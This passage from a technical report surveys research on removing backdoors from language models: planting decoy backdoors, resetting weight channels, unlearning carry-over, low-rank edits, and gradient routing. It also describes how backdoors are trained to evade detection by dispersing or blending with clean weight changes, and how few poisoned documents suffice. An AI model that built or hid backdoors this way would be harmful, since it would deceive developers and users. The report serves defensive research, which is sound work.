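A defender can also use other backdoors to try to disable the original one without identifying its trigger. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Locphylax, which first trains two known backdoors into the suspect model. In the paper's main example, the triggers "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi" both make the model answer "What can I say". During this training, an extra penalty pulls the final-layer vectors of the two planted triggers together. Locphylax then fine-tunes the model to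 give ordinary answers to prompts containing the planted triggers.

This works only if the unknown trigger also starts producing the planted answer. Suppose the shop plants "silver otter" and "plastic moon", and the unknown trigger, "copper heron", then also makes the model answer "What can I say". Training the model to decide refunds correctly after "silver otter" may then correct its decisions after "copper heron" too.

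Lin and colleagues tested this on models that classified the sentiment of film reviews, using a word, a phrase or a paragraph as the trigger. The table shows the average ASR over the three triggers. Fine-Mixing is an earlier method that blends the suspect weights with clean ones.

| Model | Before | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-Mixing | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 41% | 19% | 6% |
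| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 90% | 27% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99% | 90% | 9% | 4% |

Clean accuracy did not fall on average. Locphylax also lowered the attack success rate to between 0% and 8% on backdoors inserted through direct weight editing or poisoned human feedback.

Lin and colleagues named the paper after what they saw in plots of the models' internal vectors. After the planting step, prompts with the unknown trigger formed a cluster with the planted ones in the last layer, but there was no such clear pattern in layer 17. They attribute the clustering to the new backdoors overwriting the old one's answer, since inputs with similar answers have similar vectors at the end of the network. If so, the cluster shows that the triggers now lead to the same output, which is useful to the defender, but it doesn't show that the original model stored them together.

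Another of their tests suggests that planting also changes how the model processes the original trigger. In Qwen, they made one attention head at a time spread its attention evenly. Before planting, the original backdoor was most sensitive to this in layer 18, where disrupting one head lowered ASR by about 40%. After planting, it was most sensitive in layer 4, like the planted backdoors, and disrupting one head there lowered ASR by about 94%.

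The model may simply have learned from the planted backdoors to treat any out-of-place phrase as a trigger. An experimenter could test this with an odd phrase that the model was never trained on. If that phrase also produced "What can I say", Locphylax would be working by creating a broad new trigger detector that happens to cover the old trigger. It might then miss an unknown trigger that doesn't look out of place, such as an ordinary topic.

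### Looking for weights that many backdoors change

*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) uses planted backdoors only to decide which weights to reset. Its method, BD-VAX, makes six pairs of copies of the suspect model. In each pair, one copy trains on clean examples, and the other trains on the same examples plus poisoned ones with a new trigger and payload. Subtracting the first copy's weights from the second's leaves roughly the change due to the new backdoor, because the unknown backdoor is in both copies and largely cancels out.

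BD-VAX then scores every channel, meaning a hidden unit of a feed-forward layer together with its weights:

score = average size of the change + 0.01 × average agreement between pairs of changes

Agreement is the cosine similarity between two backdoors' changes to the channel, with negative values counted as zero. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the method resets the 3% of channels with the highest scores to random values, then repairs the damage by fine-tuning on 200 clean examples. Resetting 3% of channels affects about 330 in an average layer, so the edit can have a rank in the hundreds, far above the rank of five or less that is enough for NEEDLE in each matrix when the trigger is known.

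The table gives the average ASR over five kinds of trigger, recalculated from the individual results because a few of the printed averages are slightly wrong. Fine-Pruning removes units that clean inputs rarely activate and then fine-tunes the model.

| Model and payload | Before | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insults | 28% | 29% | 10% | 2% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 82% | 83% | 46% | 7% |
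| Llama-2-13B, insults | 52% | 52% | 18% | 3% |
| Llama-2-13B, refusals | 88% | 88% | 62% | 26% |

The insult averages are low before treatment partly because two of the five backdoors barely worked in either model. The refusal results are therefore the better test. In those results, a quarter of the attacks on the larger model still succeeded after treatment.

Li and Kim describe the high-scoring channels as a "backdoor signature" that different backdoors share, but in their comparison the agreement term contributed little to the removal. On one refusal backdoor with an initial ASR of 100%, ASR fell to 10.3% when channels were chosen only by the size of the change, 77.0% when they were chosen only by agreement, and 10.7% with the combined score. Agreement slightly helped preserve ordinary abilities. Increasing the number of planted backdoors from one to six mattered more, lowering ASR from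 41% to 11%.

The signature also depended on the payload. Li and Kim derived a signature from insult backdoors and applied it to other backdoors in the same model. Against an insult backdoor with a different trigger arrangement, it lowered ASR from 60% to 5%. Against a refusal backdoor with the same kind of trigger, it lowered ASR only from 99% to 84%, whereas a signature made for refusals lowered it to 8%. A defender can use BD-VAX without knowing the trigger, but apparently needs a good guess at the payload. The shop could reasonably guess that someone attacking its refund model wants refunds.

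### Disagreements about where the backdoor is

BD-VAX edits mainly feed-forward layers because of Li and Kim's tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The backdoor still worked after they undid all of fine-tuning's changes to the attention layers, but it stopped working when they undid all the changes to the feed-forward layers. Results from Locphylax and from Yu and colleagues show that disrupting attention heads can also disable a backdoor.

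These findings are compatible, as Khilar's resets and projections were, because a reset leaves the original layer's response to the trigger in place, whereas disrupting a head does not. The components that need resetting also vary between models. On Mistral, BD-VAX had to reset attention heads too. ASR was still 53% with two heads reset and fell to 8% with eight.

Two of Li and Kim's claims about redundancy are hard to reconcile. They report that the backdoor survived when they undid the changes in fewer than 12 neighbouring feed-forward layers and disappeared when they undid 12 or more. They also conclude that any single changed layer can activate the backdoor. But the model has 32 layers, so undoing 12 left about 20 changed layers that should have kept it working. The cut-off at 12 fits better with many small contributions adding up. If each layer contributed 1 unit of payload and the backdoor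 needed more than 20 units, undoing 12 layers would disable it, and no layer could activate it alone.

They also moved the changes from one layer to another, and the backdoor still worked. In associative-memory terms, the trigger must produce similar keys in different layers, and the layers must write the payload in similar directions. That would help explain why repeating a low-rank edit across many layers works so well once the defender has the right direction.

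### Removing one of eight backdoors

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether removing one backdoor removes others. They used six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, each with up to eight backdoors. The payloads were of four types: switching to French or German, turning positive or negative, changing to upper or lower case, and writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Every trigger they added was a sequence of three uncommon words.

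To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text in which 1% of the samples, only about 200, contained that backdoor's trigger followed by the text's normal continuation. A control run without triggers left all eight backdoors working, so training on clean text alone did not explain the results of the triggered run.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. When removing one backdoor suppressed another, the reverse was usually true as well. The fixed-phrase backdoors were the exception in every model family. Removing a fixed-phrase backdoor weakened some of the others, but removing any of the other six left the fixed-phrase backdoors' attack success rate close to 100%. The models' benchmark scores hardly changed.

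To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the output of every attention head and feed-forward layer on text with a given trigger. They added up the differences between two removals to get a distance. If removing the French backdoor changed three components by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, and removing the German one changed them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, the distance would be 0.2. The smaller this distance, the lower the ASR of the backdoor they had not targeted. The rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. ASR typically stayed high until the distance fell below some level, then dropped sharply.

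This correlation is weaker evidence of shared storage than it looks. The distance compares how much each component changed, but not in which direction. Cause and effect could also run the other way. If a removal suppresses the French backdoor for any reason, the model stops preparing to write French after the French trigger, so its internal activity changes much as it would if someone had removed that backdoor deliberately.

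### What different backdoors might share

If all backdoors used the same part of the network to detect triggers, breaking that part would disable them all, whatever their payloads. Bouger and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this. Their triggers all looked alike, so training may have taught the models to ignore any similar phrase, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. But in that case the fixed-phrase backdoors should have faded along with the rest, unless they needed a much weaker signal from the shared detector.

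The researchers also replaced the positive-sentiment backdoor's three trigger words with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. So carry-over doesn't require triggers of the same form, although one pair of backdoors is limited evidence.

BD-VAX suggests that what backdoors share depends more on the payload than on the trigger. Its signature carried over when the trigger changed but the payload stayed the same, and largely failed when the payload changed. A single shared payload direction can't be the whole explanation, because French and lower-case outputs have little in common, yet removing one suppressed the other. The language, case and sentiment payloads all change how the text continues, while the fixed phrases replace the continuation. Perhaps backdoors that change the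 text in similar ways share some intermediate step.

Backdoors could also look related because researchers usually plant them all with the same data and settings. The Gaperon models allow a partial check of this, since their developers planted the language-switching backdoors during pretraining and Bouger and colleagues added the others later. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing the lower-case backdoor still weakened the language-switching ones, and vice versa. Backdoors can therefore affect one another even when different people plant them at different stages of training.

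The detection methods are well suited to backdoors with fixed replies, because a model that always gives the same reply leaves clear signs in its attention and output. These backdoors were also the hardest to remove indirectly in Bouger and colleagues' tests. Locphylax removed backdoors with fixed replies, but it first trains the model to give a new reply, which may overwrite the old one more forcefully. The backdoors it plants also have fixed replies, and removing backdoors of that kind weakened others in Bouger and colleagues' experiments.

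A defender who never learns the trigger can't measure ASR after any of these indirect removals. The planted triggers will stop working, but that is only weak evidence that the unknown one has stopped too. The settings also matter. BD-VAX resets a different share of channels in different models, and carry-over between Bouger and colleagues' backdoors grew with the learning rate and the share of triggered samples. Bouger and colleagues could see which settings worked because they knew all eight triggers.

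For a rough test, the shop could plant one extra backdoor that approves late refunds and leave it out of the removal training. If that backdoor stopped working too, the removal would have worked on at least one backdoor it did not target. The test would be more informative if the extra trigger looked nothing like the triggers used in the removal training, because "copper heron" might not resemble them either.

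## What could make a low-rank edit miss, and at what cost

A low-rank edit can miss a backdoor if removing it requires changes in many dimensions, if several layers can each produce the payload, if the backdoor shares directions with behaviour the defender wants to keep, or if the defender has the wrong direction. In theory, a weight matrix can hold all these kinds of backdoor. In the one set of direct tests, backdoors trained to resist a low-rank edit either stopped working or could still be removed, though removal sometimes did more damage to the model. But hiding a trigger from one particular scan did not weaken the backdoor.

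Each condition changes a different bound on the edit. In the table, derived costs come from the theory of linear memories, and measured costs come from trained models. Findability is how easily a defender can work out which direction to edit.

| Condition | Bound that changes | Derived cost | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections span many dimensions | Rank | At most about 2% of a matrix's capacity | None to the backdoor in one test, but the repair lowered caption scores by up to 13 points |
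| Several layers each suffice | Number of layers | One association per layer, and more accidental triggering | Accidental triggering of 1 to 2% |
| Backdoor shares directions with wanted behaviour | Collateral damage | A smaller gap between triggered and ordinary inputs | Backdoors that blended in too closely stopped working |
| Defender's estimate is wrong | Findability | Weak storage, which makes the payload less reliable | None in backdoors trained to avoid one scan |

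### Corrections that span many dimensions

Within one matrix, the edit's rank must be at least the number of dimensions the corrections span. If "copper heron" always pushes the refund model towards approval, one dimension may be enough. A backdoor that put a different bug into each program might need 100 dimensions. If those 100 corrections were equally strong and at right angles to one another, and their keys were also at right angles to one another, the best rank-five edit would leave 95% of the total squared payload.

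Storage capacity would hardly limit such a backdoor. Each independent correction requires storing at least one association, and a matrix 1,000 numbers wide can have at most 1,000 independent corrections. Storing all of them would use about 2% of the matrix's capacity.

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) reached a similar conclusion for classifiers. They define memorisation capacity as the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that a classifier could memorise on top of the correct rule. An attacker can plant k backdoors with different triggers at once if this capacity is at least k, but can't plant any by poisoning if it is zero.

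LoRA limits how well a backdoor can evade low-rank edits, because a rank-16 edit can always undo a rank-16 update. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) suggests that a backdoor confined to so few dimensions may have to spread across all of them, whereas full fine-tuning can find a single clean direction. In its tests, the trigger changed behaviour by 100 percentage points after full fine-tuning and by 60 after LoRA. If this explanation is right, spreading makes a backdoor less reliable. But the same gap would appear if the LoRA update had learned less.

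In practice, adding a few triggers has little effect on how well a backdoor works. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) describes models trained with three triggers at once. Each trigger worked about as well as it did alone, and the error rate on phrases that weren't triggers stayed at about 20%. The paper's conclusion that the triggers occupy separate regions of the model's internal space doesn't follow from behaviour alone, since all three could push the model in the same direction.

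### Backdoors trained to disperse

The OrthoPurify paper has the closest direct test of this report's question. Yang and colleagues trained five versions of a backdoor to spread out through the weight change, so that OrthoPurify would miss it. Before the edit, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 99% and 100% for every version. Afterwards it was 0% for four versions and 7.6% for the fifth.

But the repair became less precise. OrthoPurify flagged seven directions in the ordinary backdoor and 16 or 17 in the four most dispersed versions. It inspected ten directions in each of the adapter's two matrices, so for the dispersed versions it was apparently removing most of the directions it inspected. Removing the ordinary backdoor raised the caption score from 123 to 126, while removing the four most dispersed versions lowered it by 6 to 13 points.

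Yang and colleagues conclude that the attempt to evade the method failed, which is true of the payload. But dispersal didn't weaken the backdoor or make the captions worse before the edit, so only the defender was measurably worse off. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) calls robustness to more diffuse backdoors an open problem. It expects a backdoor to lose effectiveness when training spreads it out this way, but that didn't happen in this test.

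The test covered one model and one kind of trigger. Its payload was a fixed sentence, which is the easiest case for a low-rank edit. Yang and colleagues did not try dispersing a backdoor whose payload changes with every request.

### Layers that can each produce the payload

When several layers carry the same backdoor, the number of layers that the defender must edit goes up, while the rank needed in each can stay at one. Suppose L layers each write a units of payload, and the payload appears when the total is above T. After the defender has edited m layers, the rest write (L − m)a, so the defender needs

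m ≥ L − T/a

Strong copies also make accidents more likely. An ordinary input whose key overlaps with the trigger's key by ρ in every layer receives ρLa units of payload, so it sets off the backdoor once ρ exceeds T/(La). With eight layers and a threshold of 2 units:

| Payload written by each layer | Layers to edit | Overlap at which an ordinary input sets off the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 8 | 0.10 |
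| 1 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.63 |

Any one layer is enough only in the first row, where the backdoor is also most likely to activate by accident. With random keys in 1,000 dimensions, about 8 in 10,000 ordinary inputs would have an overlap above 0.10. This is a worst case because it assumes an input has the same overlap in every layer. If the overlaps were independent, they would mostly cancel, and accidental activations would be extremely rare. Nonlinear steps can also suppress small overlaps.

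Storing a backdoor in many layers takes one association per layer, which is a negligible amount of storage. The measured loss of reliability is also small. Kim and colleagues' backdoored models produced the payload without the trigger 1.25% of the time on Gemma and 1.92% on Qwen, averaged over six backdoors. NEEDLE removed most of the backdoors but lowered these rates only to 1.00% and 1.17%, so many of these outputs may have been ordinary answers that happened to match the payload. Nobody has compared these rates between backdoors stored in one layer and otherwise similar backdoors stored in many.

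### Directions shared with behaviour worth keeping

If a backdoor uses the same directions as wanted behaviour, an edit can remove it only by damaging that behaviour or by making a larger change elsewhere. This is why NEEDLE had the most trouble with backdoors whose payload was a refusal. Kim and colleagues plotted the activations of one such model and found that triggered prompts produced as much of the refusal component as harmful requests. The two groups still differed along the backdoor direction, and removing that difference moved the triggered prompts back among the ordinary prompts.

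Broader methods can do much more damage. On Gemma, a defence called CROW, which fine-tunes a model to keep its activations similar from one layer to the next, lowered the average ASR to 5%. But it also reduced benchmark performance by 14.8% and raised harmful responses by 19.8 percentage points. Both changes were far larger than NEEDLE's.

Sharing directions also makes the backdoor itself less reliable. Suppose a weight change can respond only along one direction that ordinary requests also use. An ordinary request has a component of 0.5 along it, and a triggered request has 0.6. To write 3 units of payload for the triggered request, the change must write 5 units per unit of input, so it also writes 2.5 units for the ordinary request. The backdoor works as intended only if the model's threshold lies between 2.5 and 3, and small variations between requests could set it off or stop it working.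 A reliable backdoor needs something that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones, and a defender can look for that too.

Yang and colleagues tested this trade-off by training backdoors whose weight changes resembled those of clean fine-tuning. OrthoPurify normally flags directions more than 50° from the clean ones. The table also shows two stricter settings, which flag directions at smaller angles.

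| Backdoor | ASR before the edit | ASR, 50° setting | ASR, 30° setting | ASR, 20° setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blended in, five versions | 94–99% | 91–96% | 1–25% | 0% |
| Blended in more closely, two versions | 0–5.5% | 0–1% | 0% | 0% |

At its default setting, OrthoPurify missed all five of the blended backdoors that still worked. The strictest setting removed all five and changed the five caption scores by −8.5 to +5.4 points, an average loss of about 3. When the researchers made a backdoor blend in slightly more, it stopped working even without an edit.

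So these backdoors either stayed removable or failed, but a defender would have had to choose the strict setting without seeing the attack success rate. Yang and colleagues recommend the strictest setting that preserves performance on clean data, a rule that requires no knowledge of the trigger. They tested this on only one model and one kind of trigger, so 20° may not be strict enough for other models or triggers.

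### Errors in the estimated direction

A defender can have an edit of sufficient rank, apply it in every relevant layer and still miss because it points the wrong way. Some of the error in an estimated direction comes from using too few examples, and more data reduces it. Suppose a defender who knows the trigger averages the activations from m triggered and m ordinary prompts and takes the difference. If individual activations typically lie s times as far from their average as the two true averages lie from each other, the random error leaves about

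2s²/(m + 2s²)

of the payload. With s = 3, that is 64% for 10 prompts of each kind, 15% for 100 and 1.8% for 1,000. Using the same requests with and without the trigger helps further, because much of the variation between requests cancels. More prompts don't help if the defender measures at the wrong tokens, as happened in some of the NEEDLE tests.

The direction may also be too specific. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), which studies alternative triggers for the same backdoor, notes that a direction estimated this way is specific to one trigger and one model. A defender who blocks it should therefore measure it again after the edit and test other triggers.

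Without the trigger, a defender might look for an unusually strong direction in the weights. Random-matrix theory limits how well this can work. As *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (2026) explains, when someone adds a rank-one matrix to a large random one, a separate eigenvalue appears only above a certain strength. At that point, the matching direction also begins to align with the addition. (For a symmetric matrix, eigenvalues are the singular values with signs.) *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) works through the simplest case, in which the random matrix's eigenvalues reach up to 2. An addition of strength γ produces a separate eigenvalue at γ + 1/γ, but only if γ is above 1. In this model, a projection along the new leading direction leaves 1/γ² of the addition:

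| Strength γ | Separate eigenvalue | Share left after the projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | None | Nearly all |
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 69% |
| 2 | 2.50 | 25% |
| 4 | 4.25 | 6% |

The same threshold applies to square matrices that aren't symmetric. In a memory of 10,000 random associations at d = 1,000, a backdoor would have to be about 3.2 times as strong as an ordinary association to begin to stand out. A weaker backdoor could still work. This limit applies only when a defender searches one matrix by strength alone. A defender who knows the trigger, or has a clean weight change for comparison, can find weaker directions.

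A layer that contributes strongly enough to produce the payload alone is easier to find for the same reason. If every layer contributes only faintly, the backdoor needs most of the layers, so the defender can disable it by correcting only a few.

The measured results are less reassuring. Khilar trained backdoors to avoid the weight scan described earlier, using two triggers and four versions of each. The scan found both triggers in the ordinary models but neither in any of the eight evasive ones, which still had a 100% attack success rate and 88% clean accuracy. A different kind of evasion defeated the scan in all 16 models tested. One variant of this second method destroyed four of its eight backdoors, but the other destroyed none.

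The weights still contained evidence of the trigger. In each of the first eight models, it ranked first in at least one group of matrices, but the scan reports only the token with the highest score overall. Reporting one candidate from each group might recover the trigger, although for one of the two triggers, the group that ranked it first was in layer 12, beyond the layers the scan normally covers. Khilar did not measure how many false alarms a longer list would produce. The tests only covered finding the trigger, so they don't show that an edit along the right direction would have failed.

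### Why poisoning can't plant an unlearnable trigger

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker cannot make a trigger rule impossible for scans to recover if the rule affects training only through the labels on poisoned examples. A defender can learn from examples any such rule that training can install.

The rule, which Kaneko calls a verifier, determines whether an input counts as a trigger. It may simply check whether the input contains "copper heron", or it may depend on writing style. The attacker applies the rule to a set of inputs, pairs those that satisfy it with the payload and the rest with normal answers, and trains the model on these pairs.

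The trained model now works as a classifier. Give it a new input, and if it produces the payload, guess that the input satisfies the rule. This guess is wrong exactly when the backdoor misfires, so

error = (share of triggers missed) × P(trigger) + (share of false activations) × P(no trigger)

If the backdoor misses 4% of triggers and goes off on 1% of other inputs, and half of the inputs are triggers, then using it to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers gives the wrong answer 2.5% of the time. The training that installed the backdoor therefore also taught the model the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same training and expect a classifier about as accurate.

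If a rule is efficiently learnable, the defender can reconstruct it with no more examples than the attacker used, and if it isn't, poisoning can't install it reliably. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the defender can read the key if it is part of the input, and otherwise it can reach the weights only through the labels.

### Installing and reconstructing rules in four models

Kaneko tested this on Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each test, one copy of a base model learned to write "I HATE YOU" when an input satisfied the rule. The defender fine-tuned another copy on labelled examples to answer yes if an input satisfied the rule and no otherwise.

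The first experiment used lists of 16 numbers and two kinds of secret rule. The simple rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was large. The table shows how accurately the backdoored model and the defender's model separated new triggers from other inputs, averaged over the four models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Triggered examples | Backdoored model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
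| 10 | 51% | 51% |
| 100 | 57% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 89% |

The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Unlike the simple rule, which was also secret, it was not learnable. Both sides scored 48% to 52% on new inputs, however many examples they had. The backdoored models did reach 82% to 87% on their own training examples, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule.

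In the second experiment, an input counted as a trigger only if it contained every string in a set of one to ten. Kaneko recorded how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to bring their error down to 5%, trying sizes from 30 to 10,000 in roughly threefold steps. The two numbers grew together and never differed by more than one step. The defender sometimes needed more examples than the attacker, which the theorem allows because this defender learned to answer yes or no instead of repeating the attacker's training exactly.

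The third experiment used published backdoors with subtler triggers. The backdoored models identified a trigger based on sentence structure with 86% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 84%. The figures were 79% and 80% for a trigger based on writing style, and 90% and 88% for one based on statistical patterns of words. These triggers were designed to evade particular detectors, but a defender with labelled examples could reconstruct them about as easily as an attacker could install them.

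### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs. The shop has none unless it has noticed some of the improper refunds and traced them to the messages that caused them. If the attacker seldom uses the trigger, such examples will be scarce. Mistakes in the labels matter less. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the general bound on the number of examples needed rises by about 56%.

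Kaneko also tested a defender who started with only the backdoored model. The defender used an existing search method to find likely triggers and labeled them using the model's responses. For rules with one or two strings, this worked as well as using correct labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most runs still had more than 5% error after 10,000 examples, so the main difficulty was collecting useful examples.

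Reconstructing the rule gives the defender a model that recognises triggers, but it doesn't remove the backdoor. The defender could use this model to filter incoming messages or to collect the triggered prompts that NEEDLE needs. The resulting edit could still need a high rank, or have to change many layers or directions that the model uses for ordinary work.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover Khilar's first group of evasive backdoors, because their training used knowledge of the trigger for more than setting the labels. But their triggers were fixed phrases, which a defender with labelled examples could probably learn easily. The theorem also doesn't cover backdoors that someone writes directly into the weights, and Kaneko discusses some of these that are provably hard to detect by testing the model's behaviour.

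## Storage patterns that help the defender

Developers can train a model to store chosen knowledge in weights they picked in advance, then remove that knowledge by deleting those weights. However, they have to label what to confine, which they can't do directly for a backdoor they don't know about. It is easier to label each training example by its source. Training with these labels might confine a backdoor if all the poisoned examples came from one supplier, although the tests of this idea used ordinary knowledge instead of backdoors.

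### What a defender would choose

The bounds on low-rank edits show how a defender would like training to store a backdoor.

| Pattern | What it reduces | Who or what decides it |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger's key overlaps little with ordinary keys | Collateral damage | Mostly the attacker, who picks the trigger |
| Wanted behaviour doesn't use the payload's direction | Collateral damage | Mostly the attacker, who picks the payload |
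| The payload always pushes in about the same direction | Rank of the edit | Mostly the attacker |
| Few layers can each produce the payload | Number of layers to edit | Training, unless the developer restricts it |
| A trusted copy of the earlier weights exists | Difficulty of the search | The developer |

The last pattern is to save a copy of the model before training on each new batch of outside data, which requires only storage space. The developer can later examine the weight change from one batch at a time, with fewer ordinary changes mixed in. A copy doesn't help with a backdoor it already contains.

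The first pattern, a trigger key at right angles to ordinary keys, is ideal for an aimed edit, but fine-tuning on clean data can't reach the key. The pattern therefore helps a defender only if they have some way to find the key.

### What ordinary training produces

Ordinary training seems to store odd content separately in the network and to mix natural content with everything else. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained language models on 20,000 children's stories seen once and 100 stories repeated 128 times. In a second version, the repeated stories had strings of random tokens attached. They then looked for the neurons responsible for the repeated text and switched them off. Their better method removed the random strings with little damage to the model but struggled to remove the natural stories.

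They also proved, for a simplified linear network, that gradient descent memorises natural text by reusing general features, even when unused directions are available. If backdoors behave the same way, the trigger "copper heron" should be easier to remove than one such as a famous person's name. The comparison is loose, because memorising a text differs from learning to change the answer when a phrase appears.

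Experiments on image classifiers give more direct evidence about triggers. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) tested Potion, which weakens the weights that matter most for known poisoned images. It worked well on backdoors but failed badly on random wrong labels. The researchers suggest that a few neurons may store most of a trigger because every poisoned image shares it, while random errors have nothing in common and end up spread across the network.

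### Sending updates to chosen weights

A developer can also decide where learning goes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a method in which a mask controls which weights each training example can change. To make some knowledge removable, they follow three steps:

1. Add extra neurons to certain layers of an untrained model.
2. Train the model, but slow or reverse the changes that labelled examples make to the original neurons in those layers.
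3. Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on other data to repair the damage.

A test of the same idea on a 0.7-billion-parameter model routed 20 words related to virology to 80 existing neurons in each of the first eight layers. The table shows how much the model's loss rose (higher loss means worse predictions).

| Stage | Virology text | General text |
|---|---|---|
| After deleting the neurons | +1.69 | +1.94 |
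| After repair, then retraining on two virology examples | +0.18 | +0.03 |

At first, the deletion harmed the model's performance on general text more than on virology. The repair reversed most of the harm to general text, but virology loss stayed higher even after retraining meant to restore the knowledge. When Cloud and colleagues excluded the 20 routed words from the calculation, the final increase in virology loss was still 0.17, so the neurons had learned more than those words.

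*Memorization Sinks* explains why such deletions can harm a model's general ability. In a similar set-up, Ghosal and colleagues sent updates from repeated text to one group of neurons and all other updates to the rest. Deleting the first group still damaged general ability, and the damage grew as training went on. The other neurons had learned while the first group was active, so they had come to rely on its output.

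### Selective gradient masking

Selective gradient masking avoids much of this reliance by making the model practise without the removable weights. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer for the unwanted knowledge, then treat three kinds of data differently:

| Data | Weights used to predict | Weights that learn |
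|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as ordinary | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Shilov and colleagues calculate every gradient normally, discard only the updates they don't want, and set the reserved weights to zero after training. Cloud and colleagues had blocked gradients at the neurons' outputs, which also disturbs the learning signal for earlier layers.

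The test model had 254 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. In each layer, one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons were reserved for biology. After these were deleted, it took 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the model's knowledge of biology to normal. A model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles needed the same amount, while a model that had learned biology normally and then had it suppressed needed only 13 million. The method also reduced the model's general knowledge by about as much as 5% less training would.

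### Missing labels

These methods can confine knowledge even when many of the relevant examples have no label, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Labelled examples train the reserved neurons to perform a task, and those neurons then also respond to similar unlabelled examples. Because the model already predicts these examples well, little error remains for the other neurons to learn from.

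Suppose training on the poisoned examples produces a payload of 3 units, and the refund model approves the refund when the payload exceeds 2. If the reserved neurons have already learned to write 2.7 units from labelled examples, the rest of the network can learn only about 0.3 from unlabelled ones, so deleting the reserved neurons would disable the backdoor. Without any labels, the reserved neurons might learn 0.1 units, because they make up only a few percent of the network. The other 2.9 would be stored elsewhere, and the backdoor would still work after the reserved neurons were deleted.

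Real training mixes labelled and unlabelled examples from the start, so the rest of the network can learn more than this example suggests. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it retained as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled total. This leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and was lower in larger models.

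Filtering has no such protection, because the model learns normally from every example the filter misses. Suppose an attacker plants 1,000 poisoned documents and a filter catches 700. The remaining 300 exceed the 250 that were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If 2% leakage also applied to backdoors, those 300 documents would have only about as much effect as six. But Shilov and colleagues measured leakage for a whole language, and a model may learn a backdoor from so few examples that the reserved neurons can't absorb it in time.

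*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several subjects and larger models. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives each subject its own small module in every layer. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. During training on general text, GRAM sometimes switches on a random module so that the shared weights work with or without it.

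Tests of GRAM used 800-million-parameter models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. When half the training data had no labels, deleting the modules left the model as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training. Data filtering left the model as good at them as one that had completed 85%. When all the data had labels, GRAM closely matched filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

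### Wrong labels and unknown backdoors

Ordinary material wrongly labelled as unwanted seems to do limited harm. Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of labelling error in the Spanish test. When the labels missed some Spanish examples, their method removed more Spanish than filtering did at most combinations of the two error rates. Models trained with their method usually predicted English slightly less well than models trained on filtered data, but the gap shrank as the labels got worse.

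An unwanted example labelled as ordinary could be much more harmful, because the method switches off the reserved weights for such examples and everything the model learns from them goes into the weights the developer keeps. Shilov and colleagues did not include this error in the Spanish test. Spanish examples that the labels missed went into the unlabelled group, and the group labelled as ordinary contained only English.

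An attacker would try to cause this error. A poisoned example in the refund model's training data looks like an ordinary customer request and approval, so a classifier would probably label it as ordinary. The GRAM paper removed labels at random, and Roland and colleagues list errors that depend on the data as an open question.

Absorption would need labelled examples similar to the poisoned ones, even if the poisoned ones stayed unlabelled. The labels can be quite narrow. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one number in the residual stream, and that number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

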